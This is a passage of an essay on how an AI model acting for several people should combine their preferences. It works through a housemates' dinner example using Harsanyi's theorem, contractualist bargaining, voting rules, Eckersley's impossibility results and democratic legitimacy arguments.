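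A theorem that John Harsanyi published in 1955 is relevant to the fourth decision but may not settle it by logic alone. Suppose the assistant and all five housemates satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory and share the same beliefs, and the assistant prefers one option to another whenever all five do. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, as in the earlier formula for an assistant with several users.

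According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, AI researchers use this theorem to justify aiming for people's aggregate preferences. But the theorem doesn't specify what the weights should be, and no observation shows that an assistant ought to satisfy the axioms when it acts for a group. If Thai and the diner have the same weighted sum, so does a coin toss between them. Yet someone could reasonably think the coin toss is fairer than always ordering Thai, because it gives everyone a chance.

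### Predicting what people would agree to

A defender of the empirical view can accept all this and reply that developers don't have to make these judgements, because the users can. The assistant could ask the housemates which rule they accept, or predict which one they would agree to if they had time to negotiate, and both are factual questions.

Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, develop this idea in detail. They start from contractualism, the view that people with different values should live by terms they would all agree to under suitable conditions. Real negotiation is slow, so they propose that an AI system choose among cheaper substitutes, such as simulating the negotiation or applying a rule from an earlier agreement. In one formal version, the system picks the method *m* that maximises

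$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\prod_{i=1}^{N}\Delta u_i(x_m)-C(m,x_m)\Big]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement the method produces, $\Delta u_i$ is person *i*'s gain compared with having no agreement, and *C* is the burden of using the method. An old rule might be good enough for an ordinary Friday, while a change to the food budget might justify asking everyone.

Take the Friday when the sushi bar was closed. Ana, Ben and Chloe ranked the diner first, then Thai, then pizza. Dev and Elif ranked Thai first, then pizza, then the diner. Suppose everyone's favourite is worth 1 to them and their last choice 0, Thai is worth 0.2 to Ana, Ben and Chloe, and having no agreement is worth 0 to everyone. If the house orders Thai on a share *q* of Fridays and goes to the diner on the rest, the product of the gains is

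$$(1-0.8q)^3\,q^2$$

This is highest when *q* is one half, so the predicted agreement is Thai every other Friday.

If Dev and Elif are good cooks, and eating separately is worth 0.3 to each of them, the predicted share of Thai rises to 68 per cent. If Ana, Ben and Chloe are the good cooks instead, it falls to 35 per cent. These predictions may be accurate, since people who can manage without a deal often get better terms, but that doesn't show that good cooks should have more influence over dinner. Levine and colleagues acknowledge that contractualists could aim for something other than the highest product, such as the largest total benefit or terms that nobody could reasonably reject.

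Subtracting a cost also brings back the problem of a common scale. Multiplying Ben's utilities by ten would make every product ten times larger relative to the cost of finding a better dinner, so the assistant would put more effort into negotiating only because it measured Ben's utilities in different units.

### When people disagree about the rule

A survey about which rule to use can fail in the same way as a survey about restaurants. Suppose the housemates are choosing among three rules for Fridays like this one. Majority comparison picks the diner, the Borda count picks Thai, and ordering from the cheapest place means pizza. If the housemates judge each rule by the dinner it leads to, they will rank the rules as they rank the dinners.

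Majority comparison then beats the Borda count by three votes to two. If the assistant instead applies the Borda count to the three rules, the Borda count wins with seven points, against six for majority comparison and two for the cheapest place, so each of these two methods selects itself. The housemates could hold another vote on which method to use for choosing the rule, but the same thing could happen in that vote and in every later one.

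*Designing Rules to Pick a Rule* (2025) studies procedures for making this choice, called rule picking rules, and what makes one good. Such a procedure would make the developer's choice more systematic, but somebody would still have to select the procedure. Halpern and colleagues find a similar problem with the written constitutions that some companies use to train AI systems. A constitution itself results from combining views about principles, and somebody still has to use discretion when the principles conflict.

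The regress affects the other decisions too, because the assistant can't survey people without first deciding whom to ask. Baum compares this to the question of who gets to vote on who gets to vote. In the United States and elsewhere, women first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them.

The best reply is that people often agree on a procedure even when they disagree about the result. If all five housemates prefer taking turns to any other rule, then every method that respects unanimous preferences selects taking turns, so it doesn't matter which of these methods the assistant uses, and the regress stops. Such agreement is most likely when people don't know who will benefit from the rule, or when failing to agree would leave everyone worse off.

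Repetition can also help. *The End Justifies the Mean* (2026) argues that people should judge a reusable decision rule by how it treats them over a series of decisions. If everyone's tastes change from week to week, each housemate can expect to win some majority votes and lose others. But if tastes stay the same, majority comparison gives Dev and Elif their last choice 52 times a year. Ana, Ben and Chloe have no selfish reason to give up majority comparison in that case, so agreement is unlikely unless they care about fairness or need the other two to take part.

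Even unanimous agreement may not settle what the assistant ought to do. If Ana owned the house and the others feared eviction, they might all agree to eat whatever she liked. Most people would give that agreement less weight than one among equals. The empirical view therefore depends on an ethical premise, roughly that the people affected by a shared matter should settle it by free agreement. This premise is easy to overlook because so many people accept it.

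### Fair terms without moral agreement

Baum considers three reasons for having an AI system follow society's combined views. The first is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. The second is that developers may prefer to leave ethics to others. The third is that a large group may produce better results than a few developers would. He rejects the second because developers have to decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them before the system can learn anything. The third needs a standard for "better", and taking that standard from the group would be circular.

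The first reason still holds in a weaker form, since Baum concedes that asking people can reduce how much developers impose their own views. This point is more important than he makes it sound, because a developer who decides only that five housemates count equally imposes far less on them than one who decides what they eat.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) explain why having a say might matter. (This is Kevin Baum, not Seth Baum, who wrote the earlier paper.) Reasonable people disagree about which norms are correct, and even about whether there is one correct set, so we can't justify an AI system's behaviour simply by appealing to the correct norms. Democratic approaches instead try to justify it politically, by letting the people affected choose the norms. Steingrüber and Baum quote a warning by the philosophers Iason Gabriel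 and Geoff Keeling that building one moral scheme into AI could lead to "unjust value imposition or even domination". On this view, developers should look for terms that people with different values could accept as fair, even if the developers are confident in their own morality.

Voting can play a different role when there is a right answer to find. Suppose the housemates want to know whether a restaurant will deliver by eight, and each of them, judging independently, has a 60 per cent chance of being right. The majority will then be right 68 per cent of the time. Condorcet's jury theorem says that such a majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. But if Ana wants Thai and Ben wants the diner, neither is making a mistake that the others' votes could correct. Steingrüber and Baum point out that using the theorem for ethical questions assumes those questions have objectively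 right answers, which is hard to reconcile with doubts about whether any exist.

Another way to look for fair terms is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know which person they would be. Harsanyi reasoned that they should assume they had an equal chance of being anyone and choose the option with the highest average utility. John Rawls used a similar thought experiment to argue for prioritising the worst-off. In the example with Thai worth 0.2 to three people, the average is 0.6 for the diner and 0.52 for Thai, so Harsanyi's reasoning favours the diner. Someone who wanted to avoid the worst possible result would choose Thai, which is worth at least 0.2 to everyone. Psychologists could measure how cautious the housemates are, but that wouldn't show how cautious a fair chooser should be.

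### Leaving some comparisons open

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley argues that AI systems making high-stakes decisions shouldn't have a complete ordering. The main examples come from population ethics, where several plausible principles can together rank population A above B, B above C, and C above A. Learning values from people doesn't remove the problem, because their choices can reflect the same conflict between principles.

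The three-person cycle from earlier has the same structure if the assistant must respect every majority. It must then rank Thai above pizza, pizza above the diner, and the diner above Thai. Eckersley considers letting the system call some pairs incomparable and proves that it must do this for at least two pairs. If the assistant left only the diner and Thai unranked, ranking Thai above pizza and pizza above the diner would still put Thai above the diner.

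The assistant could instead assign probabilities to several complete orderings. When *k* requirements form a cycle, Eckersley proves that the system must give at least one of them a chance of 1/*k* or more of being wrong. For the house, that is one third. The assistant can reach this minimum by giving equal probability to three orderings:

- Thai, pizza, diner
- pizza, diner, Thai
- diner, Thai, pizza

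Each of them violates one majority and respects the other two.

Eckersley suggests that a system could act when one option is likely enough to be best and otherwise ask for supervision. This is sensible for medical decisions, and an assistant could do the same before making a large purchase for the house. But somebody has to set that threshold and decide what to order if nobody replies in time. The probabilities are also hard to interpret if no correct ordering exists. A probability of one third expresses how confident the assistant is if there is a correct ordering, but otherwise it is more like the odds in a lottery that decides which majority to overrule.

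### Using norms or axioms instead

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer negotiated norms to aggregate preferences partly because people's answers depend on the question. In their example, most users say they would enjoy a language model that could write copyrighted stories. That may be good evidence of what they would enjoy, but it doesn't show what they would find acceptable after considering the law and the writers' interests. A fair rule might give copyright holders a veto.

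The norms would depend on the assistant's role. The housemates might agree that the assistant should never order food that would make someone ill, and that it should keep private information private. It would then not need to calculate whether four people's enjoyment of pizza outweighs Elif's stomach ache. The housemates could accept the same norm for different reasons.

If people can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest following norms they would hypothetically accept, or giving each person a separate system when their choices have little effect on others. The housemates could order separate dinners and lose only the pleasure of sharing one, but they couldn't each set a different temperature for the living room. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms much more easily than on how to rank every possible result. That is plausible, but on most Fridays both Thai and the diner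 would comply with the norms, and the housemates would still need a way to choose between them.

In *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human–AI Alignment*, Rodemann, Garcés Arias and colleagues (2025) raise statistical objections to learning an AI system's goals from observed preferences. Many errors don't shrink as the data grow. If Dev works on Friday evenings and never answers the assistant's questions, observing another hundred Fridays won't correct the assistant's estimate of what the household prefers. People also react to a system that learns from them, so its earlier decisions can change the preferences it later observes.

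Rodemann and colleagues recommend starting from explicit axioms, such as transitivity, which people often endorse even though they sometimes violate it. To illustrate, they compared two methods of generating text from a language model. The first scored higher on similarity to human writing, and the second scored higher on explicit standards of coherence and variety. Human judges preferred the second method's text for coherence by 66 per cent to 34. This result supports the explicit standards, but it relies on people's observed preferences. For the house, axioms like transitivity aren't enough to choose one ordering, because the Borda count, the utilitarian sum and a dictatorship by Dev all produce transitive rankings.

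### How far facts narrow the choice

On a mixed view, facts rule out some options and a value judgement selects among the rest. This describes the Friday without sushi fairly well. All five housemates prefer Thai to pizza, so any rule that respects unanimous preferences rules out pizza. Majority comparison favours the diner, and maximin favours Thai. The utilitarian sum favours the diner if Thai is worth only 0.2 to Ana, Ben and Chloe.

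Suppose better evidence shows that Thai is worth 0.6 to them. A developer who adds up utilities would now choose Thai, as would one who protects the worst-off, though the two would still disagree about ethics. Facts can even change which rule a developer supports. A developer who favours majority votes because they expect everyone to win sometimes should reconsider after learning that Dev and Elif always lose.

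The mixed view is right that a value judgement remains after all the facts are in, but developers need other value judgements before they can start. Ruling out pizza assumes that unanimous preferences should prevail and that only the five housemates count. The figure of 0.6 depends on using the zero-one scale. Values also influence which facts anyone collects, since a developer committed to majority comparison has no reason to measure how much Ana likes Thai.

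Even if the remaining question is ethical, an answer to it needs reasons. Someone who supports the Borda count should be able to explain why a second diner opening should change what the house eats. Steingrüber and Baum distinguish uncertainty about whether ethical questions have correct answers from uncertainty about whether those answers are unique and whether we can know them. If there is one correct way to combine the housemates' preferences, the two developers face underdetermination, and a better argument might show them which way is correct. Otherwise the matter is indeterminate, and they can only look for a rule that the housemates have good reason to accept.

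### Who should decide for the house

The developer has to make the first choice, because the assistant needs a rule for its first Friday. The developer can also reasonably set limits for every household, such as a ban on ordering food that someone there is allergic to. Beyond that, it has a weak claim to decide, because one company's choice would affect thousands of homes that it knows little about. Appealing to the average user may not help much. *Position* (2026), which argues for aligning AI with people's aspirations instead of their flaws, observes that "aggregate preference" in practice means the preferences of whichever people the developer had the budget to sample.

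The account owner pays for the assistant and perhaps for the food. That is a good reason to let the owner set a spending limit, but not to let them decide how often Elif gets her last choice. The housemates together have the best claim to choose the rule, since they are the ones it affects.

Their consent should be real and informed. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that political legitimacy requires informed consent and rules that everyone can see. A system that infers people's wishes can't assure them that they count equally, as a vote does. The argument is about governments, and people wouldn't want to vote on every meal. But it supports letting the assistant predict what the household wants for dinner, as long as it asks them which rule to follow.

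The developer could therefore provide a temporary rule that counts the housemates equally, explain it in plain words, and let them replace it. The housemates would also need a rule for making changes. If a simple majority were enough, Ana, Ben and Chloe could vote for the diner every week. If changes required unanimity, anyone who liked the temporary rule could keep it forever. One compromise is to let a majority choose the rule but limit how many weeks in a row anyone can get their last choice.

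A fair process can still produce a bad rule. *Position* distinguishes the legitimacy of a process from the quality of the norms it produces, and notes that majorities have often endorsed discrimination. If four housemates voted to ignore Elif's wishes from now on, the decision would be unfair to her even if the vote were properly run.

How much consent the assistant needs also depends on how easily people can opt out. Steingrüber and Baum ask whether an AI system's norms can coerce its users. A rule for choosing dinner can hardly coerce Elif as long as she can order her own noodles. But she has to live with whatever temperature the heating rule produces, so she has a stronger claim to a say in choosing that rule.
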